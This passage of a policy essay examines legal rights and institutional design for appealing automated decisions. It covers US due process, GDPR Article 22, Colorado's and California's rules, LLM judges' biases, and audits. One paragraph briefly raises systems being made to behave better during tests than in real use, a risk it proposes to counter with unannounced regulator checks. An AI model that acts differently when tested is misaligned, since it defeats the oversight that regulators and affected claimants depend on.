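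Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, and in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915) the Court ruled that owners had no right to be heard first. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to so many people, they cannot all have a direct voice in making it, and that their protection is their power over those who do. The Court distinguished *Londoner*, in which the city had assessed a small number of people on individual grounds.

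The distance a claimant can walk is an individual fact, so it falls under *Londoner*, while the legislature's choice of 50 metres falls under *Bi-Metallic*. Her argument about the rule's purpose is closer to *Londoner*, because she is arguing about how an existing rule applies to her and not asking for a say in writing it. (*Bi-Metallic* doesn't stop anyone from arguing in court that a rule is unlawful.)

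A statistical score fits neither case well. It applies one pattern to everybody, as in *Bi-Metallic*, but no legislature chose the pattern, and voters have little power over whoever trained the model. Holmes's reason for denying a hearing is therefore much weaker here. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge in Idaho ruled that the state's formula for setting disability care budgets was so unreliable that it violated due process, although it applied to everyone in the programme.

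### How much of a hearing?

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) supplies the test for how much procedure the government owes. Officials had ended George Eldridge's disability benefits after reading reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant and inviting him to reply in writing. He wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court weighed three things:

- the importance of what the person stands to lose
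- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Eldridge lost because the Court thought officials could usually decide disability cases from standard medical reports, and because he could have a full hearing later and recover any money owed. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare, because people on welfare might have nothing else to live on and many could not write well enough to argue by letter.

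The parties in *Mathews* also argued over appeal statistics. The reversal rate was 58.6% if measured against appealed decisions and 3.3% if measured against all decisions, and the Court said that bare statistics rarely measure a procedure's fairness. The British disability figures, from half a century later, are hard to interpret for the same reason.

Suppose an American state's software denies benefits to the claimant who wrote that she can walk 60 metres. The Supreme Court has not settled whether a first-time applicant has a protected property interest, but many lower courts accept that she does if the statute entitles everyone who qualifies to benefits. Her stake in the decision is substantial, though back pay can repair much of the loss. The risk of error is high because the software relied on her own guess about how far she can walk. The main question is therefore which safeguard would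 catch such an error and how much it would cost.

The earlier example of 10,000 refusals, 1,000 of them wrong, illustrates this. As before, hearings reverse 90% of the wrong refusals that reach them and 10% of the right ones. Suppose also that a hearing costs $500, the benefit is worth $3,000 a year, and letters asking for a medical report cost $20 each and lead the agency to correct 300 errors.

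| Safeguard | Cost | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals reversed | Benefit restored to people who qualify, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to everyone refused | $200,000 | 300 | 0 | $900,000 |
| Hearing for the 290 who ask | $145,000 | 180 | 9 | $540,000 |
| Hearing for everyone refused | $5,000,000 | 900 | 900 | $2,700,000 |

On these figures, *Mathews* supports the letter and a hearing on request, but not a hearing for everyone. Courts don't calculate like this, and they defer to agencies about cost. The test also gives no obvious weight to the respect Waldron thinks a hearing shows. But it is useful for assessing an automated refusal, because a safeguard is worth little if it doesn't address the way the system goes wrong. Letting the claimant speak to an official would achieve nothing if the official could only read her the 60-metre figure from the screen.

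These constitutional rights apply only against government. A person whom a bank or employer refuses needs a statute.

### A reviewer who can change the decision

In the European Union, that statute is usually the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if European or national law authorises them. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) gives people at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as it often would for a public benefit, that law must include suitable safeguards, which the article doesn't list. A benefits claimant may therefore depend more on national law than a loan applicant does.

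The right to contest a decision presumably means more than the right to express a point of view, since the article lists both. But the GDPR doesn't specify what a person must show to succeed. For example, it leaves open whether a lender should reverse its decision only for a false entry in the file, or also for a good argument that the applicant is an unusual case.

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which covers complaints to online platforms, is more definite. If a complaint contains sufficient grounds to conclude that the platform should not have removed a post, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Users can argue about what the platform's rules mean as well as about the facts. But the platform decides which grounds are sufficient, and although out-of-court bodies can review its decision, their rulings don't bind it.

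Colorado has tried to define what a proper review involves. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces a 2024 AI law that the state never put into effect, and it covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. People who receive an unfavourable decision that an automated system materially influenced can ask how to correct the data and can request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, have training and know the main factors behind the system's output. They must also consider the relevant evidence available and not simply default to that output.

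The law has large exceptions. A company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Insurers that already follow Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms count as compliant, and most health plans and medical providers are exempt, so the law would do little about treatment refusals like those in the Medicare Advantage record. It lists public benefits among the areas it covers, but its duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether a state benefits office is one. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so someone who is denied a review can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under it.

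The Colorado Attorney General (2026) published draft rules in August, and two of their examples show how hard it is to define what a review should consider. In one, a landlord's software rejects a tenant's lease renewal because of past violations, but she has proof that investigators cleared her of some of them. The reviewer must consider the proof, since running the software again without it would be pointless. In the other, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card because her credit score is below the minimum. The reviewer only has to confirm that the software worked as intended.

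The tenant supplied a fact that the software lacked, while the customer apparently supplied nothing. The harder case would be a customer who accepts her score but argues that the limit makes no sense for someone like her. The draft also calls for considering new evidence in an "atypical circumstance", which might help her. But a reviewer who starts by checking whether the software worked may never ask whether her circumstances are atypical.

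The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. That is a poor test, because a reviewer who gives in to every well-written letter would easily pass it. A careful reviewer who upholds correct refusals would need other evidence that the review was meaningful.

Colorado revised the draft in October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that the section on human review still required more than the statute did. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter about hiring, reports that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. The August examples therefore indicate how the state's lawyers approached the problem, but the final rules may handle it differently.

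### Reasons

A claimant who doesn't know that the agency recorded 60 metres can't tell it that the figure is wrong. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result, partly so that she could use her rights under Article 22(3). A complicated formula would not be enough. If the credit company claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much she could see.

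The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. This is easy to understand, but Freiesleben and colleagues show why it may not help her win a challenge to the decision. Suppose an explanation implies that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. This strange result suggests that the model is wrong about some applicants similar to her, but it doesn't establish that the model was wrong about her. She would have much stronger grounds if she could point to a false entry or to evidence that the model had ignored. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to this evidence. The right is clearest for false entries, since the GDPR separately lets people see and correct their data.

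The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions, but not a right to have them reconsidered. Article 86 covers decisions based on AI systems in most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing eligibility for public benefits. A person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if a human made the final decision.

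It is uncertain whether she can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its *Digital Omnibus*, to postpone those duties, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses on this list. The EU's member governments adopted the part on AI on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026), and it came into force on 27 July (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Commission's proposal did not rewrite Article 86 or postpone it by name, but it postponed the chapter that defines a high-risk system. People would then have a right to an explanation of decisions by high-risk systems before the rules for identifying such systems apply, so a company could reasonably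 argue that the right has to wait as well.

In the United States, the Constitution can require that people get enough information to check a decision about them. Houston's school district judged teachers using scores from a private company's secret formula. In 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to proceed because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct, and the district later settled. Colorado's law will require companies to describe an unfavourable decision and the system's role in it within 30 days. Companies may withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they are doing so. The Court of Justice requires disputed information to go to a court or regulator, which decides what the person may see, but Colorado's law has no such requirement.

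### A human, and how much of one

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if software decides alone, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having a person approve each result. The Court of Justice limited this in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, about her score. SCHUFA said that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked, and the agency could say it hadn't decided anything.

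The limits of this test are unclear. A bank that follows a low score in 99% of cases surely draws strongly on it, but the ruling gives no figure, and an applicant can rarely find out what the bank does in other cases.

Another part of the Digital Omnibus would loosen Article 22. The current text gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The Commission proposed listing the conditions under which such decisions are allowed instead. A company could rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even if a human could have made the same decision. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that this moves away from a general ban. The proposal would keep the rights in Article 22(3), so it mostly affects how often software may decide alone, rather than what a person can do afterwards. Governments were still negotiating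 in May 2026, when they received a revised text of the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Article 22 remains unchanged until they and the European Parliament agree on a change.

Britain has already made a similar change. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations can now let software make significant decisions alone on most lawful grounds, but they must tell people about the decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so a disability claim still gets more protection than most loan applications. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", which should include cases where an official signs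 whatever appears on the screen. It doesn't specify how much thought makes involvement meaningful, though ministers can make regulations about it.

California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, define human involvement more precisely. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. If someone does all this, the system falls outside the rules. Otherwise, the business must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. There are some exceptions, such as certain hiring tools that work as intended and don't discriminate. The rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, and the decisions they list do not include government benefits.

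A California business can therefore avoid offering an appeal by having a qualified person consider each case at the start. Applicants may be better off this way if the person really considers each one. In Colorado, applicants can have a right to a review even if a person was involved, because the right depends on whether the system materially influenced the result. Staney reports that the final rules presume it did if the system scored or ranked someone and the employer looked at its output before or while deciding. Employers can rebut this presumption with evidence about the person who decided, such as how much time they had and what else they looked at.

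Crenshaw objects that an earlier version of this presumption confused correlation with causation, since a careful recruiter and an accurate tool will often agree. That is true, but it seems fair to ask the employer for the evidence, because the employer knows how the recruiter worked and the applicant doesn't.

Colorado's law does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a human. A similar law would probably not cover the British asylum summaries, however heavily officials relied on them.

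### Can an AI hear the appeal?

Lawmakers wrote most of these laws assuming that software would make the first decision and a person would reconsider it. They seldom considered that a language model could handle the appeal too.

| Law | Could an AI decide the appeal? | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Yes, as a first step, if the person can still get a human | Whether a human who relies on the AI's summary is enough |
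| AI Act, Article 86 | The article creates no appeal | When people can start to use it |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Not alone, because qualified staff must supervise | How closely staff must look at each complaint |
| UK, Article 22C | Yes, as a first step, if the person can still get a human | How much involvement is meaningful |
| US Constitution | The Supreme Court has never decided | Whether an impartial decision-maker has to be a person |
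| Colorado | Not as the review the law promises, which an individual must conduct | When a company can refuse that review as commercially unreasonable |
| California | Not if the business offers an appeal in place of an opt-out | How far the human reviewer may rely on AI |

Under the GDPR, an AI that rejects an appeal has probably made another automated decision with a significant effect. That decision would need its own legal basis, and if the basis is a contract or consent, the claimant could again ask for a human to review it. This would be true even if a human had made the original refusal. A company could still use a language model to handle the easy appeals, since people who win are unlikely to ask for a human. The human would then see only people the model had refused twice, and might be more inclined to refuse them too.

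The Digital Services Act is stricter, since it forbids platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, even if the user would accept that. But platforms receive too many complaints for qualified staff to consider each one at length, and supervision could mean reading every complaint or checking a sample. The text seems to allow something in between, but neither the Act nor any Court of Justice ruling specifies how much review is required.

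British law has allowed computers to make social security decisions since 1998, as long as an official is responsible for the computer. The wording seems to cover reconsiderations as well as first decisions. A claimant could still ask for human intervention under Article 22C and then appeal to judges at the independent tribunal. The EU's AI Act treats systems that help courts apply the law as high-risk. Its preamble, which isn't binding by itself, says that humans must still make the final decision.

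In the United States, *Goldberg* requires an impartial decision-maker who relies on the evidence and states reasons. A language model might meet these requirements, although the judges in 1970 clearly had people in mind. The rules for particular programmes are often clearer. The federal rules for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, call for hearings before "impartial officials or other individuals" who took no part in the original decision. White House guidance from 2025 directs federal agencies to offer timely human review, where appropriate, to people affected by their high-impact AI systems.

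The August draft of the Colorado rules went furthest and barred automated tools from even assisting the human review. That would stop a reviewer from copying a second tool's recommendation, but it might also rule out software that finds a medical report in a 200-page appeal. If the final rules kept the ban, companies will have to separate tools that help reviewers read the evidence from tools that recommend a decision, though a language model's summary can easily do both.

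## How can an appeal route admit facts and resist mere advocacy?

The law leaves most of an appeal's design to the institution that runs it. An agency chooses which questions to put on its form, who looks for evidence and what the reviewer reads before deciding. These choices affect how much an appeal's success depends on how well it is written rather than on whether the claim is sound.

### Grounds and boxes

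An appeal form can separate the facts, reasons and polish that a claimant can mix in a letter. It might ask whether the agency recorded a fact wrongly, overlooked one or misapplied the rule, with space for evidence under each heading. The claimant whose specialist measured her at 30 metres would pick the first ground, enter the distance and attach the report. The form would have no space for her nephew's prose.

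Numbered grounds also make a careless reply easier to spot, because readers can see which ground the agency left unanswered. In a four-page letter, an agency can skip the best point without anyone noticing. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends a duty to respond to substantial points, and a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed.

The evidence for forms is mostly indirect. Suttle and Lillis gave their judges continuous prose, so their results don't show how much of the advocate's influence separate fields would remove. Forms also can't establish that the entries are true. Software can check that the distance on the form matches the distance in the report, but *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should contain, acknowledges that such checks verify only consistency. A forged report can pass them, so if a document would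 decide the case, somebody should confirm it with the clinic that issued it.

Forms can also keep people from presenting relevant facts that don't fit the fields provided. Mr S, the security guard caught up in Robodebt, correctly confirmed his income for the year, but the system needed the dates when he had earned it. The student accused of cheating has drafts and a version history, but a form about submitted answers may have no place for either.

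An open field can solve this if a different reviewer reads it. The model would consider only the listed grounds, and an official with power to make exceptions would read anything in the open field. The claimant who argues from the purpose of the distance test would write there. But this lets free-form argument back in, and everyone will have a chatbot write it if the open field offers better odds than the boxes. The official can limit this by first moving any checkable fact into its proper field, then considering the remaining reasons only if the case still depends on them. Cases in the open field also shouldn't wait much longer than others, or people will use the wrong box to avoid the delay.

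The agency can learn from what claimants write. If 50 of them describe spending the afternoon in bed after a walk, the form should ask everyone what happens after they walk, so that the next claimant doesn't have to think of mentioning it.

### Help with the facts

An appeal form is little use to people who don't know what to put in it. Good advisers are valuable largely because they know which documents matter, so an agency can reduce capture by giving every claimant that guidance. It can tell claimants which facts it relied on and what evidence would change the result, and contact them if something is missing. Changed awards rose sharply after British officials began asking PIP claimants for more evidence, which suggests that this works.

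A person refused because of a statistical score may need to experiment with the scoring system. Freiesleben and colleagues propose *what-if access*, which lets people see how the model's output changes with different inputs, and Stewart works out a similar scheme in detail. In his example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 in an automated hiring screen with a pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. This evidence about the system gives her grounds for an appeal without requiring her to write persuasively, and the employer has to justify the difference.

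People could use the same access to learn what to lie about. Stewart would limit each person to 50 tests and, in areas such as fraud detection, let only licensed representatives run them. These limits make it harder to map the whole model, but a single test can still reveal which answer would have passed. Checking the facts people submit protects the agency better than secrecy does. Organisations could also cheat by making a system behave better during tests than in use, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

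All this costs money, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that answering every piece of new evidence could be a burden. But they question whether an institution that can't support challenges properly should automate the decision at all.

### What the reviewer reads

A neutral summary can remove much of an appeal's polish before anyone decides the case. One model lists the facts, the evidence for each and the reasons, in plain language and a standard order. A second model or an official then decides from that list. The summaries of the nephew's letter and the claimant's own should look much alike.

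The danger is that an appeal will leave out important facts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, found that models checking the notes were worse at noticing omissions than errors. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including new prompts and more votes, but none made the checks good enough to use on a single note. They also cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and a similar share of the omissions.

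An agency therefore can't count on a second model or a busy official to notice that a summary has left out the afternoons in bed. The claimant is much more likely to notice. Parties who use the American Arbitration Association's service already check its summaries. A benefits agency could send the claimant the summary of her case and give her time to correct it. People who struggle with forms will struggle with this too, so each line of the summary should link to the passage it came from, and the reviewer should be free to read the original.

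Most benefit appeals also have only one side. Suttle and Lillis suggest that sycophancy largely disappears when two sides argue, because the model no longer has a single user to agree with. An agency could get the same effect by presenting an argument for the original decision alongside the claimant's. But the better advocate usually won their two-sided contests, so the arguments have to be evenly matched. If the agency used a stock paragraph, it would lose to any polished appeal, and if it had a top model write its argument, a claimant writing for herself would be overwhelmed.

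The agency could instead have one model write both arguments, at the same length, from the summary the claimant has approved. But a capable model can still write a plausible case for an unjustified refusal. It should be allowed to report that it found no good argument, and the claimant should be able to answer any it does find.

The judging model can then read the two arguments twice, once in each order. If its answers differ, a person decides. At the rates Suttle and Lillis found when they reversed the order, an agency with 3,300 appeals would send people about 370 of them with the steadiest model and about 1,900 with the least steady. (Ordinary appeals are easier than their cases, so they might produce fewer disagreements.)

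Agreement between the two runs doesn't prove that the answer is right, because a model that gives too much weight to good prose may do so in either order. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on assurance for AI in public services, points out that agreement between configurations from one model family is not independent evidence. A judge from another company would therefore be a better check than a second run. The paper also notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If reviewers saw only the disagreements, they would miss the cases where the model is consistently wrong, so they should also get a random sample of the agreed cases.

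### Does a person correct the machine?

Several experiments suggest that people often don't correct an algorithm's errors. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with advice from a supposed AI. In the first, 150 Spanish participants read witness statements in three cases, and the advice was wrong in the third. The wrong advice made them less accurate, especially when they saw it before giving their own judgement.

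Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials see its rating and either confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. This doesn't prove that officials defer blindly, since most of the ratings they accept may be correct low-risk ones. But someone who sees the answer first and only has to confirm it has little reason to think hard.

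People may also intervene in the wrong cases. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found, in an online experiment with 292 participants, that people were less likely to adjust an algorithm's recommendations when they were least accurate. Letting people make adjustments therefore made the decisions worse.

Professional experience doesn't solve the problem. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for jobs or loans. Some got advice from an AI that considered gender and nationality. Although warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, they followed it as often as others followed an AI that ignored both. They may not have been deferring, though, because participants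 earned more if the person they chose performed well, and the discriminatory models were more accurate (about 92% against 85%). In interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and a benefits official may feel a similar loyalty to the budget.

More accurate software can make the reviewer's job harder. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested whether untrained people could spot false matches made by face recognition software. They caught about 80% at the strictest setting, but became less effective as stricter settings left fewer errors to find. On the usual reading of the paper's sensitivity score, people who caught that many false matches would also have rejected roughly four in ten correct ones.

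Field studies are more encouraging. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a selective American university. Two similarly accurate models scored 19,545 applicants from 1 to 10 and gave different scores to 73% of them. The researchers chose at random which score admissions officers saw. When the models disagreed, applicants whose higher score was shown were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The officers seem to have relied on their own judgment. But the data can't rule out an effect of one percentage point, which would raise a typical applicant's chance by about a quarter, since only about 4% of these applicants were admitted.

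Lee and colleagues also summarise earlier field research, which had mixed results. Staff who screened child welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, more than halved the racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced. In another child welfare study, staff were less likely to follow a score that was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But in Kentucky, judges replaced recommended bail terms with harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. Additional information helped a model predict the decisions of these judges but not those of weaker judges, so the better judges were probably using it.

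People seem to help most when they have relevant information that the software lacks. Admissions officers, for example, read essays and recommendation letters, and a reviewer with a new medical report is in a similar position. Human review is therefore a more promising safeguard when an appeal brings a new fact than when it asks a person to reconsider the same file. However, the studies concern routine oversight, not appeals, in which somebody has already pointed to a possible mistake.

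Reviewers also need skills, experience, motivation, time and the ability to disagree with the system, according to Agudo and colleagues. Their results suggest that reviewers should record a view before seeing the machine's. In an appeal, reviewers will know that the agency refused the claim, but the agency can withhold the score and any draft ruling until they have read the evidence. This takes longer than confirming a recommendation, so an agency that expects the same number of cases per day will probably not get independent judgements.

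Officials may be allowed to disagree with an algorithm but find it impractical to do so. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers who decide benefit claims. One participant noted that caseworkers might be short of time and have to justify any departure from the tool's advice in a report to quality assurance staff. This failure is hypothetical but plausible, since a tired official will agree with the tool if disagreeing takes half an hour and agreeing takes one click. Agencies should require the same written reasons whether caseworkers follow the advice or depart from it.

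The professionals in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarizes that study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. For appeals, this data should include how often careful auditors later disagreed with them, both on appeals they granted and on appeals they denied.

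### A test for wording

An agency can measure how much presentation affects outcomes. It takes 200 closed appeals and has someone write a plain version and a skilful version of each, with identical facts and reasons. The system then decides both. Suppose the outcome differs in 24 cases, or 12%. Some of these differences will be ordinary variation between runs, so the agency submits the plain versions again. If this changes 8 outcomes, or 4%, about 8 percentage points are due to wording. With only 200 cases, the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from about 3 to 13 points.

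The direction of the changes also matters. Random variation should favour each version about equally, so suppose it accounts for eight of the 24 changes, four each way. If the other 16 all favour the skilful version, it succeeds where the plain one fails in 20 cases, the reverse happens in 4, and good writing raises the success rate by 8 percentage points. If the 24 changes split evenly, wording still affects people's results, but skilful writing gives no overall advantage.

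Reviewers can then work out which outcome was right in each pair. If the skilful version mostly won claims that deserved to succeed, the system is overlooking facts in plain letters, and a better summary might help. If it mostly won claims that should have failed, the system is rewarding polished writing.

Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, ran a test with this structure on 150 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. They changed only the statement in which authors declare how they used AI, and six AI reviewers rated each version they received twice. Declaring help with writing or code made no significant difference. Declaring that an AI agent had done much of the research significantly lowered the ratings from three reviewers. The researchers then simulated a conference where a single AI reviewer chose the papers. When one accepted paper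 at a time carried the agent statement, the significant penalties led to rejections 8 to 18 percentage points more often than a second review of the unchanged paper did. (The statement reports a fact, so this isn't a pure test of wording.)

The reviews cost about 5.8 cents each, so the 600 decisions in the agency's test would cost about $35. Most of the expense would be staff time spent checking that the skilful version hasn't turned a hint into a new fact. *Beyond accuracy* recommends running comparisons and unchanged repeats in the same period on a fixed version of the model. Otherwise, a model update between runs could look like an effect of wording.

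A system that refused everyone would pass this test, so the agency should run a second one that keeps the wording but changes one decisive fact, for example by reducing a measured distance from 60 metres to 30. Nearly all the outcomes in the second test should change.

### Refusals that nobody appealed

Even a perfect appeal route can't help a claimant who never appeals, like the one who put her refusal in a drawer, but random audits can reach some of these people. In the earlier example of 10,000 refusals, 9,811 still stand after the appeals, and 820 of those are wrong. If auditors examined a random 400 of the 9,811, they would expect to find about 33 errors. Allowing for chance, that result would suggest that between about 550 and 1,090 wrong refusals remain. Since reviewers reversed 189 refusals on appeal, the agency would estimate that appeals correct only about 15% to 25% of its wrong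 refusals.

An audit needs more care than an appeal, because most of the refusals it covers are right. Suppose the auditors were as accurate as the reviewers in the example, who reversed 90% of the wrong refusals they saw and 10% of the right ones. They would report an error rate of about 17%, twice the true figure. Two auditors working separately, with a third to settle disagreements, would reduce this overestimate.

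Auditors should speak to at least some of the people in the sample as well as read their files. The claimant who wrote 60 metres has a file that supports her refusal, and only someone who contacts her will learn that she can walk only 30. Auditors should also check some approvals, because people seldom appeal them.

Courts face a similar task when a debtor doesn't respond to a claim and the creditor asks for a default judgment. Somebody has to check that the creditor's papers meet each legal requirement, with nobody there to argue the other side. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people with these checks by citing the relevant documents. It raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by more than a quarter. They also made 62% fewer mistakes about one of the balances they had to check. A similar tool could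 make audits of benefit refusals cheaper, and any error the auditors find may lead them to others with the same cause.

### How open should the route be?

Every appeal route should let people correct facts. How sure a reviewer must be before reversing a decision, and how far reasons alone can change it, should depend on the decision. Let *P* be the chance that a refusal is wrong, *R* the harm of leaving a wrong refusal in place and *G* the harm of reversing a right one. Reversing does less expected harm when *P* × *R* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *G*, which means when

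*P* > *G* ÷ (*R* + *G*)

If upholding a wrong refusal is as bad as reversing a correct one, the reviewer should reverse a refusal that is more likely wrong than right. If upholding a wrong refusal is twice as bad, a one-in-three chance that the refusal is wrong is enough to reverse it. If reversing a correct refusal is twice as bad, that chance should exceed two in three.

High stakes on both sides don't change this threshold, but they justify spending more to reduce the uncertainty, for example on a hearing or a second medical opinion. Reversibility does change the threshold, because a mistake that nobody can undo does more harm. The institution can sometimes make a mistake easier to undo by continuing to pay a benefit during the appeal or delaying a deportation until a judge has ruled.

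The more judgement a rule allows, the more an appeal can rest on argument alone. An argument about the rule's purpose is relevant if the legal test is whether a person "cannot get about", but under a 50-metre walking test it should go to someone with power to make exceptions or change the rule.

| Decision | Mistake that is harder to undo | Room for judgement | Suitable openness |
|---|---|---|---|
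| Parking fine from a camera | Neither | Little | Accept simple proof and decide quickly |
| Benefit with a 50-metre test | Wrong refusal, if the person has no other income | None about the distance | Reverse on moderately strong evidence, and send other reasons to someone who can act on them |
| Benefit for people who "cannot get about" | Wrong refusal, for the same reason | A lot | Consider reasons as well as facts, with a person deciding |
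| Removal of a post that may incite violence | Wrong reversal | Some | Consider context, but keep the post down until the evidence is strong |

People will disagree about some of these entries, particularly about how bad each mistake is. If the law doesn't settle the matter, the agency should publish its own answer before it buys a model. Otherwise the threshold will depend on how the developer happened to train the model, and claimants will be unable to find out what it is.
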